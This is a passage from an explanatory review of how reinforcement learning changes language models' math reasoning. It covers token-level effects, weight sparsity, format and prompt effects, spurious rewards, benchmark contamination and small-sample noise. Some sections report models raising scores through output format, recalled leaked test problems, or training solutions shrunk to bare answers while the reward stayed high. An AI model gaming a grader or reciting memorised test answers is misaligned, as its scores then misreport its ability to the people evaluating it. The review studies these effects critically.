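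However, the differences are small. In two of the three runs, the best staged model beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by only three and five test problems. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the staged version, because Li and colleagues used the best test score from the whole run for each of the other three methods but chose the staged model without looking at the test.

A problem's difficulty also changes as the model learns, so difficulty estimates can go out of date, just as fixed solutions do. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary GRPO run, estimating the success probability on each from 32 solutions. The average success probability rose from 66% to 80%. Of the problems that began in the medium difficulty range, only 21% were still there at the end. Some of this turnover is measurement noise, since an estimate near one half has a standard error of about nine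 percentage points, and most of the problems that left a range later came back to it. The ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, which may explain why an order fixed in advance still worked well.

Noise may also partly explain why the hardest range did harm. If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, it has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight attempts, which is enough to put the problem in the hardest range (one to three correct). It has only a 6% chance of producing the two or more that the next easier range requires. The hardest range therefore includes many more problems that the model can barely solve. On those problems, GRPO gives a large positive advantage to a single correct solution, which may owe more to luck than to a method worth repeating. Successes are even rarer in curricula that try to make unsolved problems solvable.

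## Where the change lies in the text and in the network

At most positions in a solution, the trained model ranks the same token first as the base model does. To test whether the few differences account for the gain in accuracy, researchers generate a solution with the base model and substitute the trained model's top token only where the two differ.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran this experiment on MATH-500 with four pairs of base and trained models. They gave both models in each pair the same preceding text and compared their most probable next tokens. The last column compares the base model's average entropy at positions where these tokens differed to its average entropy where they matched.

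| Base model and training | Different token, within the base model's top five | Different token, outside the top five | Entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.6 |

When the two models chose different tokens, the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second or third. This happened mostly where the base model gave similar probabilities to more than one token. In the problem about Natalia's clips, it might happen after "In May she sold 48", where the next token could be a division or a multiplication sign.

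When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This proves less than it seems to because they used greedy decoding. A base model that takes the trained model's first choice wherever the two differ writes out the trained model's solution, so the accuracies would have matched even if the models had disagreed at 90% of positions.

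The low number of disagreements is more informative, because the experiment's design doesn't guarantee it. Akgül and colleagues also tried replacing the base model's token with a random one from its top twenty, which gave accuracy no better than the base model's and often worse. This control is rather easy to beat, since many of those twenty tokens would spoil any solution. In a third test, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, without checking where the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where the choice of token matters, though in this test the tokens at those positions still came from the trained model.

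Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, sampled solutions instead of decoding greedily and used a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model wrote each solution, but they took a single token from the trained model whenever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. With a model trained by GRPO, changing about 38 tokens per solution (3.9%) raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. With a stronger model trained by DAPO, it took about 280 changed tokens (7.8%) to raise accuracy from 8% to 44%. In the reverse experiment, replacing 5% of the GRPO model's tokens, or 10% of the DAPO model's, with the base model's tokens lowered accuracy to about 8%.

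The GRPO model mostly changed tokens where the base model was uncertain, but the DAPO model also changed many that the base model had predicted with high confidence. More extensive training may therefore affect more than the uncertain tokens. Even so, Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed the distributions at many more positions than DAPO did.

### The opening word and the later choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to separate the kinds of borrowed token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The results therefore come from a small model, on problems it mostly fails even after training.

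Mixed decoding samples the next token from the base model when both models rank the same token first, and otherwise uses the trained model's top-ranked token. Most tokens are still sampled at random from the base model, so the resulting text and accuracy may differ from the trained model's.

| How the model wrote its solutions | pass@1 | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
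| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

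The trained model usually starts with "Alright, I have this problem", and all 1,920 mixed solutions began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, without further input from the trained model. The exact figure is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The word may help partly by stopping the base model from continuing the chat template instead of starting on the problem, since it replaced "Assistant" in 43% of the mixed solutions.

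The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points to the score with the forced opening. Some of this gain could come from avoiding random sampling at difficult points. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using the base model's first choice where the two models disagreed, which added 1.5 points. The remaining 3.7 points must come from what the trained model chose. The base model's first choice is a better control than a random token because it is nearly always a plausible way to continue.

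Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the later replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or reflective words such as "Wait".

Still, one "Wait" can matter. AIME 2025 asks for the number of integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = (3x+2y)(4x-3y) = 0$$

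One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both groups, so the answer is 117 rather than 118. In one mixed solution, right after the sum of 51 and 67, the base model's top-ranked next token would have started a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The solution then continued, mostly in the base model's own tokens, with a check for overlap and reached 117. The base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts, and the mixed decoding solved it in 10.

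Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule did not help. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the word wherever the base model started a heading directly after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per solution, so the number of pauses can't explain the difference in accuracy. But both rules were crude, and one that takes account of the preceding calculation might do better.

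### Power sampling as a test of sharpening

The trained model's tokens are mostly ones that the base model already considered likely. This fits the idea that training is a form of sharpening, which concentrates probability on solutions that the base model already favoured. If that were all, a developer could get the same gain without training by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model. Power sampling attempts this by drawing whole solutions with probability

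$$P(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 4$. This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with step A in 40% of its solutions and always finishes them the same way. It starts with step B in the other 60%, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. Each solution that starts with B then has a probability of only 6%. Power sampling chooses A more than 99% of the time, while applying the fourth power to the first step alone chooses it 16% of the time.

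There are too many possible solutions to list, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. The table shows pass@1 for this method and for ordinary decoding.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
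| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training, but on AIME it brought no consistent benefit. This makes sense because power sampling favours likely solutions whether or not they are correct, while training with checked answers favours correct ones. The 4-billion-parameter base model gets most attempts right on MATH-500 but only one in ten on AIME. On the problem about integer pairs, its most common answer was 168, in six of 16 attempts.

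The sampler itself probably caused part of the failure. On AIME, the share of solutions without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that favouring likely solutions, at least with this sampler, cannot replace training on hard problems. Training could still work by raising the probability of correct solutions that the base model rarely produces.

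### Why a few tokens can matter so much

The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% borrowed from the trained model came to about 250 tokens per solution. Each borrowed token became part of the text from which the base model continued. The borrowed tokens made the base model's solutions nearly twice as long as its usual average of 3,248 tokens, and almost as long as the trained model's average of 6,504.

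In the clips problem, replacing a multiplication sign after "In May she sold 48" with a division sign changes the rest of the solution, even if the two models predict the same token at all other positions when given the same text.

Small improvements at each step can raise the success rate substantially over a long solution. If a problem has ten points at which the model must choose well, and it has a 0.8 probability of doing so each time, it solves the problem in 11% of attempts. At a probability of 0.95, it succeeds in 60%. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more borrowed tokens per solution.

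### Training only where the model is undecided

If the useful changes fall mostly at high-entropy tokens, a developer might be able to ignore the others during training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested this with DAPO on three Qwen3 base models. They first measured entropy in more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B. Over half had entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.67. Words such as "suppose", "since" and "however" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy.

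They then restricted the updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion one and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion one. On AIME 2025, the largest model gained 11 points. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

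A developer can leave most tokens out of the update because near-certain ones hardly affect it. The improvement on larger models is harder to explain. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that their method keeps the model exploring, since entropy stayed higher during training. The largest model's solutions were also about 1,400 tokens longer on average than with ordinary DAPO, which may have helped.

Akgül and colleagues dropped repeated sampling altogether. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, takes 20 solutions per problem from the base model and keeps 50 problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. At high-entropy positions, it raises the probability of tokens from correct solutions and lowers that of tokens from incorrect ones. At all other positions, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

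ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two models that other teams trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. ReasonMaxxer cost about $5 in computing time, compared with about $600 and an estimated $6,300 for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average was 44.0% with ReasonMaxxer, compared with 40.9% and 43.6% with reinforcement learning.

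Akgül and colleagues' method weights each solution by the same normalised advantage as GRPO. Although they call it free of reinforcement learning, it is closer to a single round of GRPO on fixed data, limited to a few tokens. Including incorrect solutions improved results here too. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 39.8% when trained only on correct solutions, and 50.2% with the full method.

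The scores also leave some doubt about how much of the gain comes from better mathematics. Akgül and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 37.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Tu and colleagues had measured the same model at 64.8%. If a prompt suits a base model badly, training can raise the score a lot just by changing the format of the output. One of the rival models scored 5.0% on AMC23, compared with 21.6% for its own base model, so the prompt may have lowered its score too.

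### How much of the network has to change

A change in a few tokens could still require changes throughout the network. One way to find out is to limit how much the network can change. A low-rank adapter leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-32 adapter, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

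Akgül and colleagues trained such adapters to imitate the next-token probabilities of models trained with reinforcement learning, using solutions to only 100 problems. Adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model matched the reinforcement-learning models on MATH-500 and GSM8K. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter reduced to 688,000 parameters (0.04% of the model) scored 48.2%, compared with 49.2% for the reinforcement-learning model and 23.3% for the base model.

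This shows that a small adjustment is enough to reproduce the behaviour once a trained model exists to copy, but not that ordinary training makes a small adjustment. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training. The figure was 81.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and 86.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After SFT, only about 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged.

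The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and the changes had almost the highest rank possible. An update can have high rank even if it changes few weights. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns alters 0.1% of its entries but can have rank 1,000. An update of rank one, on the other hand, can alter every entry. Since low-rank adapters also succeed, quite different changes to the weights can produce similar behaviour.

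Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models had almost the same weights as the old ones and did at least as well on every test, with 72.2% accuracy on MATH-500 compared with 69.8%. But a developer can only identify which weights to freeze after a full training run.

### Small updates and rounding

Much of this apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most of these models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With a typical step of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

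Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can build up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit values.

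Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models again, using a test suited to this format, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite evidence that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored with 32 bits, with no gain in accuracy. An unchanged weight is therefore poor evidence that the weight was irrelevant to training.

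Rounding doesn't explain everything, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms in one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with roughly 37% to 47% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal at each layer. The findings are compatible, since two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions, but they are evidence against a single fixed "reasoning" adjustment common to every run.

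How many weights change seems to depend more on the source of the training solutions than on the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct solutions left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They also found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made hardly any difference.

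Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring changes in the model's outputs rather than its weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and two other tasks. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as SFT with a smaller KL divergence from the base model, even without a KL penalty. They argue that on-policy training can only reinforce solutions the model already sometimes writes, so it tends to settle on a successful policy close to the starting one. SFT can pull the model towards whatever style its examples have.

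KL divergence also predicted how much the model's other abilities declined, whereas the number of changed weights did not. The change in the model's predictions is therefore probably a better guide to what training does than how many weights changed.

### Probes for mistakes inside the network

Even a small change in the weights could help a model represent its own mistakes more clearly. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They examined 13 versions saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over these steps.

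The experiment used problems that the model had solved correctly, with an arithmetic error planted in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, was tested on whether it could detect the effect of the error at a later step. Its score was the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flawed case above a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing.

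When the error was an added 3, the probe's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions of the model, with no clear trend. Results for two other kinds of error were just as flat. The same type of probe distinguished early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps, so the method can detect some effects of training. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output more than its internal representation of errors.

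The conclusion applies to one very small model and to elementary arithmetic. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there may not have been much internal change to find. The earliest version had already gone through 200 steps of training, so any improvement before then would not show up.

A probe also measures only whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. Training could leave the internal signal of a mistake unchanged but make the model more likely to stop and check when the signal appears. The "Wait" before the overlap check in the AIME problem would fit that account. A direct test would be to give every version of the model the same planted mistakes and count how often each version corrects them.

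## How much of the gain is format or remembered problems

A program that checks answers can mark a model wrong for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Suppose the grader reads only what is inside a box, and the model answers the problem about Natalia's clips with "She sold 72 clips altogether" but doesn't box the number. The model gets no credit, even though 72 is correct. Training it to add the box raises its score without improving its arithmetic. A higher score has several possible explanations of this kind, and each predicts something that better reasoning does not.

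| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model puts its answer where the grader looks | Little change when the grader accepts any format | A lenient grader; the best prompt for the untrained model |
| It finishes before the token limit | A smaller gain under a higher limit | A higher limit |
| It uses a style that it already handled well | Gains from rewards unrelated to correctness, only in models with that style | Random rewards; other model families |
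| It recalls the test problems | Gains on old tests but not on new ones | New or computer-generated problems |
| Chance | A gain that vanishes when someone repeats the test | More runs and more problems |

### A poor prompt lowers the starting score

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with different templates, the fixed text around each question. The model scored 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1-Zero template, 50.6% with Qwen's own, 61.6% with four worked examples and 69.0% with the bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like its training data. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score 19.4 points above the result with Qwen's default.

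A training run that starts from 50.6% with Qwen's template and ends at 70% has therefore gained one point over what the untrained model could already do. Differences in prompting probably also explain why Akgül and colleagues got such a different starting score for this model from Tu and colleagues.

### Formatting first, then perhaps some reasoning

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a paragraph break, so researchers can see which of them training strengthens or weakens.

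In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary of 12,288 features from the base model and all its later versions, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO, mostly at layer 27 of 28. Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger respond to paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, the symbols that mark off formulas, and arithmetic operators, while those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting phrases. Du and colleagues call the first group formatting. That name fits paragraph breaks better than operators, since writing "48 / 2" is part of the calculation.

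The reward required a correct answer inside a tag or box. The table separates that strict score from accuracy in any format.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

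Short training more than tripled the strict score, but the model found the right answer to only about four more problems, assuming a test of about 120, as the confidence intervals imply. Adding the features that training strengthened to the base model's activations had much the same effect without training, while adding random directions did not. The format also carried over between tests. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH-500 under the strict grader but only 3 under the lenient one.

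The early plateau came from a learning rate that shrank towards zero. When Du and colleagues resumed training at a constant rate, accuracy counting correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The difference is 13 problems, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so a larger test is needed to confirm it. They also estimate that adding features recovers around 80% of the benefit of training, but this can only refer to short training. Measured against the longer run, the strict score of 19.2% recovers 40% of the gain.

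Some features do seem to be involved in arithmetic. Removing a small set of them from a trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. The arithmetic features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain, so the effect of training here is harder to reproduce than a change of format.

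A simpler way to control for format is to give the base model worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Format could therefore account for almost all of the gain on GSM8K, but only about a third of the gain on MATH-500, the harder test.

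Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training but solved afterward. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 samples. This is weak evidence that training only brings out existing ability. The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and even a problem with a 5% success probability has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64. The set is also small. If one such problem in ten were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Since these are grade-school problems, the result provides almost no evidence about hard ones.

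### Rewards from a coin toss

If training only brings out a familiar style, the reward may not need to depend on the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a common wrong one added 24.1, rewarding solutions by coin toss added 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8.

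Training with coin-toss feedback brought the model to 70.8%, close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got from the untrained model when given only the question. Much of the gain could therefore come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. Llama and OLMo models usually showed little change or got worse when the reward was random or wrong, and the OLMo models gained substantially only from correct labels.

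One difference between the families is how often they write Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even with useless rewards. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, much as forcing "Alright" helped another Qwen model. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

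Code cannot explain the whole gain. With random rewards, the share of solutions using code rose to 95.6%. If accuracy had not changed either for solutions with code or for those without, this rise would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing "python", format rewards stopped helping, but rewards for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500. With correct labels, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language, which suggests that it was learning more than to write code.

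### Tests the model has seen

Leaked problems also raise a model's score before training, so they explain a gain only if training makes the model recall them more often. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what models remembered by showing each one the first 60% of a problem's text and letting it continue.

| Model and test | Completes the problem word for word | Gives the correct answer |
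|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench from May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench from May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen filled in the missing 40% of MATH-500 problems word for word too often to have inferred the text, so its training data almost certainly included much of the benchmark. The model also completed the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025.

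Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. The answers have long decimals, so the researchers rewarded each response by how close it was to the correct answer. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results without reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

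"Reasoning or Memorization?" concludes that useless rewards work on Qwen because of contamination, not because the model is strong at mathematics. Its experiment with long arithmetic expressions supports this but doesn't isolate it, because the expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help on them. Shao and colleagues make a closer comparison, between two years of the same competition. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

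Training can also make a model memorize answers. In one long run by Du and colleagues, the model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving only the answer in a tag, while the reward stayed high. The model still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

### The dispute over random rewards

It is still unclear how rewards assigned by coin toss can change a model in a consistent direction, since the average advantage is zero. One possible explanation is GRPO's clipping rule. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the rule stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token at 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which reinforces whatever the model was already likely to produce,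 whether Python or a remembered answer.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this. In its runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, but their results varied widely across random seeds, so a few runs from either group aren't enough to resolve the disagreement.

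The same paper reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. A smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not gain in the same way. The paper concludes that contamination does not explain the improvements. Its evidence shows that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. It doesn't show that the Llama model gained without contamination, because the paper also reports signs of contamination in both that model's base and its teacher.

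In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open and suggested that training brings out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. In their February 2026 revision, they propose clipping as the explanation and say that large gains from random rewards do not reflect a real improvement in ability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such rewards as a standard control. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers at which a model switches from reasoning to recall. For those tests, it treats as leaked any question that the model gets right only after training, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

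### Solutions that run too long

The length limit of 8,192 tokens may also explain part of the Llama result. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a much smaller Qwen model, which had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 84.9% on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. It also reports that lower limits reduced the scores of models of this kind. The Llama model's starting score of 65.6% looks low by comparison, so it may have reached the limit before finishing some problems. Training could then have raised its score simply by making it finish sooner.

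GRPO's division by length can also make solutions needlessly long. If two wrong solutions each have an advantage of −0.58, each token in a 100-token solution receives −0.0058, but each token in a 400-token one receives only −0.00145. Training therefore penalizes long wrong solutions less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct solutions more per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps explain why solutions grow during training, which others had interpreted as a sign of deeper reasoning. With Dr. GRPO, their variant without this division, wrong solutions did not keep growing and accuracy held up.

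Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer solutions were more often wrong, even when the model had finished them. This doesn't show that length causes errors, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

### Thirty problems

A single attempt at each of 30 problems, with an accuracy of 50%, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or 9.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. For the difference between two such models, tested independently, the standard error is 12.9 points, so a lead of four problems is only about one standard error. With 500 problems, a single score has a standard error of 2.2 points.

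Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs on the small contests. The 15-point figure is probably a range, because independent attempts on 30 problems cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs, which averages out luck in sampling, but the test still has only the same 30 problems.

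For example, Liu and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model Oat-Zero scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, solving 13 of 30 problems in a single greedy run. Its average over ten runs under a common evaluation procedure was 28.0%.

### The gains that remain

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested many published models under that procedure, with prompts and sampling settings suited to each. SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and Open Reasoner Zero was trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The "Instruct" models are Alibaba's own further-trained versions.

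| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 17.3% | 29.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% | 34.9% | 39.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 25.7% | 30.1% |
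| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 34.9% | 38.7% |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting, and leaked problems would produce the same pattern. Other teams had further trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and most of the resulting models showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was an exception, rising from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025 and also improving on the larger tests.

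Open Reasoner Zero has the clearest gain on new problems, from 0.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Part of this gain may come from format, since the base model could answer hardly any AIME questions, but the trained model also scored twice as high as Alibaba's Instruct version.

The evidence for a real gain is stronger on Minerva Math. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's 272 problems word for word. When Liu and colleagues prompted the untrained model with only the question, its score was not the 17.3% in the table but 21.3%. Oat-Zero still scores 13 points higher than that, a difference of more than three standard errors, so a better prompt, verbatim recall or luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

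## Whether training reaches problems the base model cannot solve

A gain that persists with better prompts, on new problems and across repeated runs can still have two explanations. Training may only make correct solutions more frequent on problems the base model could already solve, or it may let the model produce solutions that the base model could not. In the first case, a developer could in principle replace training by drawing more samples from the base model and choosing well among them.

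Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Frontier systems solved famous open mathematical problems in 2026, but these systems go through several stages of training, and the proofs do not show which stage gave them the ability.

### What many attempts can reveal

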